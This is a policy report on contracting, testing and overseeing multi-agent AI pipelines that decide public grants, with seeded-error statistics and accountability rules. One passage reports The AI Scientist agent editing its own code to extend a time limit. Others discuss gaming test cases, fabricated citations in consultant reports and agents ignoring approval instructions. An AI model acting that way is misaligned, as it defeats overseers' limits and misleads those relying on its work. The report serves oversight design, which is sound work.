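| True error rate of the new version | Chance that the ministry rejects it |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 4% |
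| 3% | 29% |
| 5% | 89% |

The test would usually catch a serious decline but miss a small one, so the contract should state the number of cases as well as the pass mark. It should also bar the new version from handling real applications until it passes. The GSA clause gives the buyer time to test a successor but, as Zava describes it, does not require the contractor to wait for a good result.

The ministry would need to prepare the known answers before any notice arrived, because that takes about 50 hours and a 15-day trial contains only about 11 working days. It should also keep the test in its own software. Zava points out that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation service on the same day that Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired, so a customer who relied on both would have had to rebuild the test while choosing a new model.

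### Tests and records

Under the final clause, the government may run its own automated tests on the same system its staff use, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Zava recommends trying this during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate copy would not show how the real service behaves. For the grant office, a full test would run from scanned applications to letters, with the executor disconnected.

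A limit on errors across the whole pipeline would be new. The contract could set separate limits for wrong refusals and wrong approvals, since a system could meet a combined limit by refusing almost everyone close to the income threshold. GSA's March draft contained another helpful term, which treated the government's test cases as government data and did not require the government to share them. A supplier that had the cases could adjust the agents to pass those 300 files without improving their performance on other files.

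Buyers have another reason to run the tests themselves, which is that even an honest supplier has an incentive to choose cases on which its product does well. Most suppliers' test reports are presumably honest, but fraud is a risk too. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports a US appeals board's finding in a case of possible fraud involving Veterans Affairs.

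Records help the ministry work out what caused an error. Zava reports that the GSA clause requires access to a summary of the steps an agent took, the models the router chose, the sources the system retrieved and the human reviewers' access. The duty applies only "to the extent" that the system performs and records these functions. The stricter March draft would have required the reasons for each choice of model, with links to sources and relevant excerpts.

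The weaker version might not explain the library association's letter, because the intake agent may never have recorded which column it read. The ministry should specify that every figure in a case summary comes with its page and position in the original document, and that every failed search appears in the summary. These requirements would also speed up review, because the reviewer could go directly to the right part of the scan.

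A log of an agent's reasoning is less valuable because, according to the GSA clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

The contract also has to specify how long records are kept. GSA's final clause requires contractors to permanently delete government data, including backups and caches, when a contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects applicants' privacy, but it could destroy the evidence in an unfinished appeal. The ministry should export the records before the contract ends and keep them at least until the last appeal deadline has passed.

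### Stopping the system and paying for mistakes

The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a language model "at any time". Both earlier drafts tied suspension to performance problems. The broader right is better for an office that suspects a fault but has not yet proved it. Under the earlier drafts, the executor could send hundreds of letters while the two sides argued over the evidence.

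It also gives the government more room for misuse. The same clause allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content" but does not define the phrase. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that it could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was less open to political use than the drafts but still left officials some room to pressure a vendor. A ministry could keep the power to stop immediately and promise a written reason within a few days, based on tests named in the contract.

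If the product is a pipeline of agents, the contract should let the buyer stop one agent without shutting down the others. If the executor is stopped, for example, the intake agent can keep sorting files while officials examine the letters. The contract should also state what the ministry pays during a suspension. It should guarantee access to pending cases, because the right to suspend is of little use if the ministry can't open its own files without the product.

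The clause helps less with the cost of mistakes. GSA makes a contractor liable for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause, capped at 25% of the affected order. On a €400,000 order, the cap would be €100,000. Suppose a fault caused the ministry to approve 20 ineligible grants of €18,000 each. The ministry could lose €360,000, none of it a removal cost. It might recover some of that money under the contract's ordinary terms, but only if those terms cover wrong outputs.

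The parties could instead divide the cost of correction by cause. The supplier would pay for rechecking affected files and sending new letters if its product broke an agreed limit or if the supplier changed it without notice. The ministry would pay if it caused the problem, for example by withholding the attachments from the checker to save money. When a grant is wrongly refused, the extra losses are the staff time and the harm from the delay, not the grant itself, which the ministry would have paid anyway.

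| Term | Closest precedent | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| List of models | GSA's March draft required disclosure of all AI systems | A separate entry for each agent, with versions, origins and inputs |
| Model changes | GSA's final clause provides a 15- or 30-day trial | No use on real cases until the new version passes the buyer's test |
| Error rates | GSA's final clause allows government tests of the deployed system | Limits on wrong refusals and wrong approvals for the whole pipeline |
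| Records | GSA's final clause requires summaries of recorded steps | The source of every figure, a note of every failed search, and storage until appeals end |
| Suspension | GSA's final clause allows it at any time | The power to stop one agent, with access to pending files |
| Cost of correction | GSA's final clause covers removal costs up to a cap | Payment for rechecking and new letters, according to who caused the error |

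### Reports that consultants write with AI

Public bodies also buy AI-drafted work without buying an AI system. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps apply penalties to welfare recipients. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and repaid the final instalment of about A$98,000. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

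A similar case followed in Canada, where Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to staff its health service. The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in November 2025 that the plan contained at least four false citations. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI to support a few citations, not to write the plan.

Firms that advise others on AI make these mistakes too. Hale (2026) writes in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication by KPMG, another large consulting firm, was full of AI hallucinations.

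GSA's clause would not ordinarily have covered the Deloitte reports, because it excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A consultant's drafting tool is usually for internal use only. Australia's model clauses for sellers that use AI in their services are more relevant because they address disclosure and records of that use. A buyer of reports needs terms like these even if it does not plan to buy an agent.

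Disclosure alone would not have exposed the false references. The contract could require the consultant to supply a copy of or link to every source, with the passage that supports each claim, and let the buyer withhold the last payment until someone has checked them. The original Australian report listed 141 references. Checking them all at ten minutes each would have taken 23.5 hours, and that labour would have cost little compared with the price of the report. The buyer could ask the consultant to do the checking, but an official should still open a random sample of the sources.

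### Will suppliers accept these terms?

Suppliers objected to several parts of the GSA drafts, partly out of concern for trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a new protection in the June draft for source code, model weights and trade secrets. The terms proposed here don't require suppliers to disclose any of these. A supplier can name a model without revealing how it works, and the buyer can count wrong letters without seeing any code. A supplier that considers its choice of models a commercial secret could disclose the list to the ministry in confidence.

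A harder problem is that the supplier may not control the information. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that its members could not compel model makers to reveal intermediate steps. That objection is fair if the buyer demands everything that happens inside a model. It is weaker if the buyer wants a record of which document an agent opened or which search failed, since the supplier's own software runs those tools and can log the results.

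Small suppliers face the greatest burden. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) warned that they might struggle to give notice of changes when their product runs on a commercial platform that updates often. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased start and lighter compliance duties. A buyer could address much of this concern by asking small firms to forward the model maker's notices promptly, and by running and paying for the tests itself. It should not drop the tests, because a wrong refusal harms an applicant just as much when the supplier is small.

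Testing also costs the buyer money, and a town council with a few dozen grants a year may not have 300 closed files. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer*, a guide to buying AI, says some of its suggestions may feel "wildly impossible" to officials in difficult circumstances. Several councils could buy the same product under one contract and pool their closed files. For a very small fund, it is simpler to have an official read every application.

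Pooling would also give the councils more bargaining power, which matters in this market. Even the US government settled for "reasonable efforts" on access to new models and "best efforts" on testing tools. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the US General Services Administration (GSA) still has to balance protecting sensitive information against the risk of deterring vendors. A single ministry will probably get less than GSA did, particularly from a company that sells the same product to thousands of other customers.

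An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would let the ministry keep the same version for as long as it liked, because no company could retire it. But the ministry or a contractor would have to host and secure the model, and an old version might make more errors than a newer commercial one. In the US, GSA's rules on foreign control treat open-weight models less favourably than fully open ones, whose code and training data are also public.

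If the ministry replaces its grants product with a rival's, the new product may run on the same model and misread the same accounting template. Comparing the two suppliers' lists of models would reveal a shared model before the ministry paid for the move. A central purchasing body could also keep a confidential register of the models behind every agency's agents. When one office found a serious fault in a model, the register would show which other offices needed to check their files.

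## What should a pipeline have to show before it may act?

A good contract lets the ministry test and stop its agents, but the ministry still has to decide which test results would justify letting the executor send a letter. The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues has the fullest list of options, and matches each way a group of agents can fail with controls against it. Some controls prevent a failure, such as software that rejects a case summary with no income figure. Others limit the damage after a failure, such as a delay that lets staff withdraw a letter. An office also needs to test whether these controls work and log what each agent did.

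Reid and colleagues prescribe none of these controls, because the right choice depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. That makes sense for a framework that covers banks and online marketplaces as well as ministries. But an office that decides who receives public money should have to meet a minimum standard before its agents act. The seven requirements below are a proposed standard.

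| Requirement | What the grant office would have to show | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents only where necessary | Why simpler software cannot do each agent's task | Expert judgment |
| Pass structured fields at handoffs | Software stops a summary with a missing field | Expert judgment, and studies of past failures |
| Check facts against the source early | The share of wrong figures caught before the eligibility agent starts | Experiments |
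| Test the assembled system | Error rates for finished letters, starting from the scans | Expert judgment |
| Limit what the executor may do | It cannot send a letter without the required approval | Established practice in security and management |
| Delay actions that are hard to undo | Staff can withdraw a letter before it leaves | Expert judgment |
| Keep the stop control outside the system | How many letters leave after someone orders a stop | Expert judgment, and a few incidents |

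Only the early source check has direct experimental support. The others can still be sound without a trial. For example, an executor with no access to the payment system cannot make a payment.

### Designing the pipeline

The simplest way to avoid errors between agents is to use fewer agents. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider a fixed workflow first, and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that fixed workflows suit some uses better. In the grant office, ordinary software could compare the income with the €250,000 limit and fill in a standard letter. The ministry might need a language model only to read messy scans and consider whether two grants fund the same project. No experiment described so far compares agents with fixed workflows in an office. But Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did no better than single agents on average,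 so an office has no reason to add agents by default.

At each remaining handoff, the agents should fill in a form instead of writing free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney without specifying the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would have found those two fields empty and asked for the missing details.

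The grant office's form could have fields for the records proposed for the contract, such as the source of each figure and the result of each search. Those fields would have exposed the failed search of the grants register, but not the library association's false income, because €262,000 is a valid entry. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in groups of agents came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The study shows that poor coordination is common, but not how much a form helps. Singh and Pawar call the comparison between structured handoffs and their own gates an open question.

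The source check has to come before the eligibility agent uses the income. A second reader, human or agent, would take the figure from the scan without seeing the summary, and software would hold the file if that figure differed from the summary's. In the snowball experiment, the first of three gates caught most of the planted errors, and only one of the gates' 266 interventions challenged a correct figure. But the first gate already had the right answers, and two readers of a blurred scan would disagree more often.

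Fixed software should make the comparison wherever possible. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested ways to check research claims against recorded evidence. A rule-based program found all 553 planted faults, while an AI judge with the same evidence found 61.8% and one that also had a calculator found 57.7%. The program can still miss errors if its rules allow small differences. In a smaller test, 18 of the planted errors were off by 0.01. The program missed 12 of them when it ignored differences of up to 0.01, and all 18 when it ignored differences of up to 0.02. The grant office should therefore allow no difference between the two incomes, since the library association's figures are only €48,000 apart and a generous margin could hide that gap.

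### Testing it and limiting what it can do

Testing agents separately can miss errors that arise when they interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the whole system in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated copy, a small pilot, and full service with monitoring. During the second stage, the ministry could switch off the grants register and see whether the eligibility agent stops. It could also plant a false income figure and measure how long an official takes to trace the error to the summary.

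Each stage can give a flattering result. A pilot often has more human supervision than the full service will have, which can hide problems between the agents. To allow for the difference between a simulation and real use, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor:

expected failure rate in service = failure rate in simulation × safety factor

If 1% of letters are wrong in simulation and the ministry chooses a factor of 3, it should plan for 3%, or 300 wrong letters in every 10,000. The factor is a matter of judgment, but it should be larger when the simulation is less like the real office.

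Their 2025 report also advises organisations to limit an agent's actions rather than try to control its reasoning. The ministry can't guarantee that the executor will interpret every instruction correctly, but it can withhold the password for the payment system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners, recommends separate roles for agents that read information and agents that act on it. It also advises that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents never change their own privileges. The agencies wrote mainly about attacks, but these limits also reduce the damage from accidental errors.

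An instruction such as "do not send refusals without approval" is a weak limit, because an agent may ignore it. The Singapore framework advises enforcing approvals through the system itself where possible. In the grant office, the email server could block any refusal that lacked a code from the approval software, even if the executor tried to send it.

The executor's letters should also wait in an outbox, perhaps for a day, so that staff could compare a sample with the applicants' accounts. If they found a misread template, they could withdraw every letter that depended on it.

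The stop control needs to work even if the agents malfunction. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes The AI Scientist, an experimental research agent that sometimes exceeded its time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its experiments faster. The grant office's stop control should therefore run on a separate system that no agent can change, and it should cut off the executor's access to email and payments. Stopping an agent must also stop any agents it has started.

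The design section of Australia's *Agentic AI addendum statements* requires agencies to build in fail-safes, which includes setting minimum technical requirements for kill switches. One useful requirement would be a limit on how long the switch takes to work. If an office sends 4,000 letters in seven hours, a switch that takes ten minutes to work could let about 95 more wrong letters go out. The ministry should time a real stop before launch and repeat the test after major changes.

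### How many wrong letters would each check leave?

In an invented example, agents write 10,000 letters, and 300 contain a material error, meaning one that changes the decision or the reasons for it. An AI checker catches 60% of the errors and leaves 120. If a second checker made independent mistakes, it would catch 60% of those and leave 48. But a checker similar to the first may catch only 15% of the 120, which leaves 102.

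If the ministry instead checks the facts against the applicants' files before the eligibility agent starts, and catches three quarters of the errors, 75 errors remain before any AI checker reads a letter.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Wrong letters left |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 300 |
| One AI checker | 180 | 120 |
| Two similar AI checkers | 198 | 102 |
| Early source check | 225 | 75 |
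| Early source check and one AI checker | 236 to 270 | 30 to 64 |

The last row is a range because the errors the source check misses may be harder for the AI checker to find. The AI checker leaves 30 errors if it still catches 60% of them, and 64 if it catches only 15%.

The early check beats the two AI checkers only if it catches more than 66% of the errors. It also cannot catch mistakes of interpretation, so if 60 of the 300 errors concern whether two grants fund the same project, even a perfect check of the figures would catch only 240.

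Reading the scans twice also creates work. Suppose the second reading wrongly disagrees with the summary on 1% of the 9,700 correct files. Officials would have to examine those 97 files as well as the 225 real errors. At ten minutes each, this would take about 54 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to check all 10,000 letters. The ministry can replace every invented rate in this example with a measured one if it knows how many errors its checks miss.

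### Choosing errors to plant

The office's own mistakes are the best starting point for a seeded-error test. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects, 11 of which came from objections the project's co-lead had raised during earlier work. The test also included 69 changes without defects, because a checker that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

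The researchers planted some defects twice, once with a software test that exposed the defect and once with a test that missed it. A ministry could similarly plant a false income in two files, one where a tax record would reveal it and one where only the scan would.

Easy errors are useful for a first trial. *PiSAs* (2026), a study of how agents handle information from several users, includes a test of AI judges on local faults such as a statement that contradicts itself. A checker that misses these isn't ready for harder tests. But catching them is little evidence of how it would handle the library association's letter, which was consistent throughout.

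To imitate that letter, the tester must put the false income in the summary, the recommendation and the letter. If the tester changes only the letter, the checker can find the mismatch without opening the accounts. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes this precaution in a study where agents wrote software from a guide with planted errors. The researchers also changed any other text in the guide that would have revealed an error, and they did not tell the agent that the guide contained a defect.

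Planted errors may differ from the ones that agents really make. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a test of checks on agent-written software. The agent wrote no faulty programs, so the researchers could measure detection only on 46 faults they had planted. An office should therefore keep comparing a random sample of real letters with the original files, and add any new kind of error it finds to the planted set.

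In *From Prose to Properties*, AI judges sometimes rejected a faulty case but gave the wrong reason, so the grant office should count a catch only if the checker identifies the planted error. It should also report results by severity, as Song could after grading the 150 planted errors as critical, major or minor. Otherwise a checker could earn a high score by finding misspelt names while missing wrong refusals. An official should also review apparent false alarms, because Song's program counted a real defect as a false alarm if nobody had planted it.

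### Hiding the errors without harming applicants

An office can test its AI checker in an isolated copy of the pipeline that uses the same model and instructions as the live service. Any test files planted there should have the same format and quality as the others, so that nothing marks them as tests.

Testing people is harder, because their attention depends on their workload and on how often they expect to find an error. Reid and colleagues recommend putting known errors into the normal approval queue. They also suggest giving someone ample time to establish the right answers for past cases, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under normal conditions. A large difference would suggest that the reviewers have the necessary skill but not enough time.

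Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. Planted errors should be rare. A grant reviewer who handles 42 letters a day would see about 1.3 real errors at the 3% rate in the example, so even one planted error a day would nearly double the number. At one test a day each, three reviewers would take 34 working days to complete 100 tests. The ministry should use the results mainly to set workloads and improve the process. If it punishes individuals for every miss, they may try to guess which files are tests instead of reading each one carefully.

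No planted error should affect a real applicant. The ministry could use fictional associations and give each test file a code that reviewers cannot see. The email and payment systems would block any file with that code, even if a reviewer approved it. After each test, a second official would confirm that no test files remained in the queue or the main database. The office would also need to exclude these files from its published figures.

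### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a checker catches all 100 planted errors. Its true miss rate could still be about 3%. If the checker misses a share m of such errors, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses none of 100 is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. With m at 3%, this is:

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048, or 4.8%

If a pipeline catches all 100 planted errors, the office can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%. A perfect result would not be surprising even if the true rate were 1% or 2%. As a rule of thumb, when the pipeline misses none, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of planted errors.

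| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matters when an office divides its test cases among several kinds of error. If the 100 cases contain 20 wrong incomes and the checker finds them all, it could still miss 14% of wrong incomes in later cases.

Most checkers will miss some errors. If one catches 60 of 100 errors in a test, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. If it catches 240 of 400, the range narrows to between 55% and 65%. The number of wrong letters that get through depends on both the checker's miss rate and how many letters contain errors. If 300 letters out of 10,000 contain an error and the checker misses 3% of those, nine wrong letters get through.

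### Three levels of permission

A pipeline should receive its powers in stages. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends starting with low-risk tasks and extending the agents' independence gradually. The grant office could use three levels, each requiring its own evidence as well as the evidence for the level before it.

| Level | What the agents may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
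| Draft only | Write summaries and letters, while an official decides from the original file | Tests on closed cases, working logs, and a source for every figure |
| Act reversibly | Sort files, update a working copy of the record and place letters in an outbox, from which an official releases them | Planted-error results for checkers and reviewers, and a successful trial of undoing the agents' changes |
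| Act irreversibly | Send acknowledgements, request missing documents, or approve small grants that meet every fixed rule | An audited pilot, error rates no worse than the existing process, and a timed stop test |

Under this proposal, the agents would never send a refusal by themselves, because wrong refusals are hard to detect and correct. Canada's guide is stricter and would require a person to confirm even a small payment unless staff could easily reverse it.

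The Singapore framework describes a similar system at Dayos, an automation company that handles its own IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm an error would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent completes about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. People handle the riskiest 10% without the agent. The framework gives no error rates for any of these levels, so the example doesn't show how safe this division of work is.

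Password resets are also unusually easy to correct, because an employee who still cannot log in will complain at once. The WA Government considers whether effects can be detected, as well as reversed, in its risk tiers. A ministry could in theory reverse a wrong approval, but in practice someone would have to notice it before the association spent the money.

The evidence needed for the highest level takes time to collect. If the ministry wanted to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of these automatic decisions were wrong, it would have to check 1,000 of them and find no errors. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 167 hours. The ministry might reasonably decide to keep the agents at a lower level.

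Permission to act should apply only to the version of the pipeline that passed the tests. Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent with a changed prompt or different tools is effectively a different agent to test. After such a change, the grant office should return the affected agent to drafting until the new version passes the tests.

### When to pause and what to report

Staff under pressure to clear a queue will find reasons to keep the system running, so the ministry should decide in advance what triggers a pause. Some events call for a pause at once:

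- An error could affect other files, such as a misread accounting template. The office should hold every letter that depends on that template.
- An agent takes an action outside its permissions, or the log of its actions is missing.
- A supplier changes a model or an instruction without a test.
- The stop control fails, or the reviewers' queue passes its limit.

For ordinary errors, the office needs a numerical rule. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1%, checks 300 random letters a week and pauses if at least seven are wrong. If the true rate is 1%, the office would pause by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the rate rose to 3%, it would pause in about 80% of weeks. A lower threshold would detect problems sooner but interrupt the service more often.

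*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The grant office could stay open during a pause by having the agents only draft while officials make the decisions. Before restoring the agents' permissions, the office should reproduce the fault, test the correction on new cases and search earlier files for the same mistake. Someone who does not manage the service's targets should approve the restart.

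The Five Eyes guidance covers incident response but sets no reporting deadlines. The ministry could require staff to tell the accountable official on the same day. It could then report to a central government body within 72 hours, the limit the US purchasing clause sets for material violations. The first report should state what happened, how many files it may affect, which versions were running and which checks the error passed. The office can add the cause later.

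Reports should also cover errors that a check or a staff member caught before they did harm. Reid and colleagues observe that public databases mostly record failures after they become public, while organisations keep quiet about subtler ones they find themselves. If one office's source check stopped 40 misread accounts in a week, another office using the same model without a source check would need to know.

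### Comparing the pipeline with people

Officials misread accounts too. Rejecting a pipeline for making 64 mistakes in 10,000 letters would make little sense if the existing staff make 200. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends comparing agents with human teams and with past performance, but gives no error rates for people. No known study measures how often officials make mistakes when deciding comparable grants, so the ministry would have to measure its own staff's error rate.

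The ministry could run the pipeline on a random sample of closed applications without acting on the results. Experienced officials would then decide each case from the original file, without knowing what the agents or the earlier staff had decided. If staff were wrong in 3% of cases and the pipeline in 1.5%, the ministry would need about 1,530 files for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes a file, the officials' review would take 255 hours. A small office could pool its files with other offices or accept a less certain comparison.

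The ministry should compare wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately, because a pipeline can make fewer mistakes in total and still refuse more eligible applicants. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 applicants and wrongly approve 100, while the pipeline wrongly refuses 130 and wrongly approves 20. The pipeline makes 50 fewer mistakes, but 30 more eligible associations lose their grants. The ministry should also check whether the mistakes fall mostly on applicants with poor scans or unusual accounts.

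Errors from a pipeline may also cluster, as with the misread accounting template. Officials who follow the same faulty guidance can also repeat a mistake, but a pipeline can spread one within hours. The ministry should therefore compare the largest group of related errors as well as the average error rate.

These safeguards delay decisions, and an association waiting for a ramp or a family waiting for a hardship payment may suffer more from the delay than from a small risk of error. The fair comparison is again with the existing process. If officials take 40 days to decide and the pipeline takes five, applicants still get a decision 34 days sooner with a one-day hold. The ministry could also release approvals immediately and hold only refusals, if it can afford the extra wrong payments. If the checks made the pipeline slower than officials and no more accurate, the ministry should leave the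 decisions with its officials.

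## Who answers for a wrong decision, and how can it be challenged?

Whether agents or officials decide, they will refuse some eligible applicants. If the library association were one of them, it would need somebody at the ministry to explain the decision, correct it and compensate for any loss. When five agents have handled the file, the ministry may first struggle to work out what happened.

### Why the cause is hard to find

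An investigation can fail because the records are incomplete or split between agents. Even with complete records, it can fail if nobody can tell which step was decisive. Reid and colleagues describe a harder case, in which no single step was decisive because several reasonable actions combined to cause the harm.

Suppose an association's treasurer is in hospital and attaches a note asking for extra time. The intake agent omits the note because its summary covers only the fund's three conditions. The eligibility agent finds that a bank statement is missing, the drafter sets the standard ten-day deadline, and the executor closes the file when no reply arrives. The association loses its grant even though each agent followed its instructions.

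The library association's case does contain a clear mistake, but several agents handled it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a checker for an earlier agent's error if catching such errors was explicitly its job. The grant office's checker only had to compare the letter with the other agents' documents, so by this rule the intake agent is at fault. But the rule covers only agents, and the ministry's staff decided not to give the checker the accounts.

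Chen and colleagues also tested how well AI tools can find the cause of a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each. The best method that worked from the records alone named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time when it had complete records and the right answer to the original task. With only the agents' outputs, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are no longer the strongest.

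*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tests a method for finding the decisive step in a failed run by checking how each agent used the information it received. The tests covered 1,228 failed runs, some with errors that researchers had planted. On every set of runs, the method found the decisive step at least as often as the seven other methods tested, and 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a model given the whole record. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but an agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer.

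A log showing that the agent had used the program's result would not have revealed this misreading. A link from the case summary to the scanned accounts would show the source of the income figure, but somebody would have to open the scan to see that the figure was in the wrong column. Investigators can use these tools to decide where to look first, but the tools are wrong too often to determine who should face discipline.

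### What the record must contain

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that groups of agents usually lack a reliable trail from a claim to its evidence. The trail has to serve people with different needs.

| Who needs the record | What they need to find out | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which fact and which rule led to the refusal | The figure, the page it came from, the rule, and how to challenge the decision |
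| Court | What grounds and evidence the ministry had when it decided | The file as it stood that day, the reasons, and the official with legal power to decide |
| Auditor | How often the fault occurs, and in which other cases | Each agent's version, inputs, outputs and failed searches, in a form that staff can search across cases |

*AUDITA* (2026) proposes auditing the event instead of the system when groups of agents cause harm. The association needs this kind of audit because a certificate that the pipeline is 98% accurate would not explain why the association was refused.

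The fields that Chen and colleagues recorded are a good starting point for a record of what agents did. For every step, they kept its place in the sequence, the agent's identity, its full input, its output and, where available, the raw logs of its tools. They also kept each system's configuration. Ordinary software, not the agents, should write this record as events happen. Each agent also needs its own login and a named owner. Reid and colleagues warn that when an account is shared, investigators may be unable to trace an action to anyone who authorised it.

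The ministry can test its records before a dispute arises. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct completed cases and measuring their accuracy and speed. If a reviewer new to the association's file can't find the wrong column within an hour, an applicant's lawyer probably can't either.

### Should one official answer for the outcome?

Before launch, the ministry could name an official who answers for every letter, including letters no person reads. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding the agent at fault. The Australian addendum requires an accountable person.

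When a named official answers for a decision, applicants have someone to address and at least one person has a strong reason to prevent mistakes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robots in emergencies, describes how citizens may otherwise get no explanation from public bodies, and there may be nobody aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. A supervisor in name only does not solve these problems, according to the paper.

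The main objection comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which introduced the term that Passi and Singh apply to powerless overseers. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made serious mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. A grant reviewer who has 19 seconds per letter could likewise be blamed for errors that the system's design and management helped cause.

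This is a good argument against blaming the reviewer, but it does not rule out naming someone more senior. Responsibility should come with authority, time and information. The head of the grants programme could fairly answer for the letters if they can refuse to launch the pipeline, stop it, hire reviewers and see its measured error rates. Without those powers, the head would be blamed as unfairly as the reviewer. A minister who rejects the head's written request for more reviewers should answer for that choice.

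*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and argues for strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Responsibility would rest entirely with the people who configure the agents. Strict liability makes sense for compensation, because the library association cannot find out who chose the checker's inputs. The ministry should repair the harm first, then recover what it can from its supplier. Strict liability is a poor basis for disciplining individuals, since even a careful official can oversee a system that makes some mistakes.

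### What can an applicant demand?

Who is responsible for a wrong decision, and how it can be challenged, depends on the country, the type of decision and sometimes on whether the applicant is a person or an organisation. The table gives the main general rules. The EU column covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the other two cover federal agencies.

| Demand | EU | United States | Australia |
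|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public bodies must disclose significant decisions made solely by automated means | Agencies must give notice before ending a welfare benefit that someone already receives | From 10 December 2026, agencies' privacy policies must describe significant automated decisions that use personal information |
| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic involved | A brief statement of the grounds for denying a written application | For many decisions, written findings, evidence and reasons on request |
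| Human reconsideration | A law that authorises automated decisions must include safeguards, such as human review | M-25-21 tells agencies to offer it for high-impact AI where appropriate, but creates no enforceable right | Internal review of many benefit decisions |
| Appeal | A complaint to the data protection authority, or a court case | Any appeal the programme offers, then a court that can set the decision aside | A tribunal that can decide many cases afresh, and courts that review legality |
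| Compensation | Payment for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the GDPR | No damages in an ordinary court challenge to an agency's decision | A discretionary scheme for defective administration, or a court claim |

These rights have gaps that matter to the grant office. The GDPR protects only individuals, so the library association would have to rely on national administrative law. The strongest protections also cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means, and a ministry might argue that its letters don't qualify because a reviewer clicks to approve them. That argument is risky because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the rule, so an office should check the current text.

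Automation can make it unclear whether a decision exists. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeal court held by two to one that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A government that lets agents send letters should therefore state in law that applicants can challenge those letters as decisions.

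A ministry can offer more than the law requires. Its refusal letter could disclose that agents prepared it and include an image of the page with the income figure. The volunteers would then probably notice that the figure came from the wrong column. If they object, an official should start from the accounts rather than the agents' summary, and the ministry should keep the grant money available until the review ends.

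### Can an AI write the reasons afterwards?

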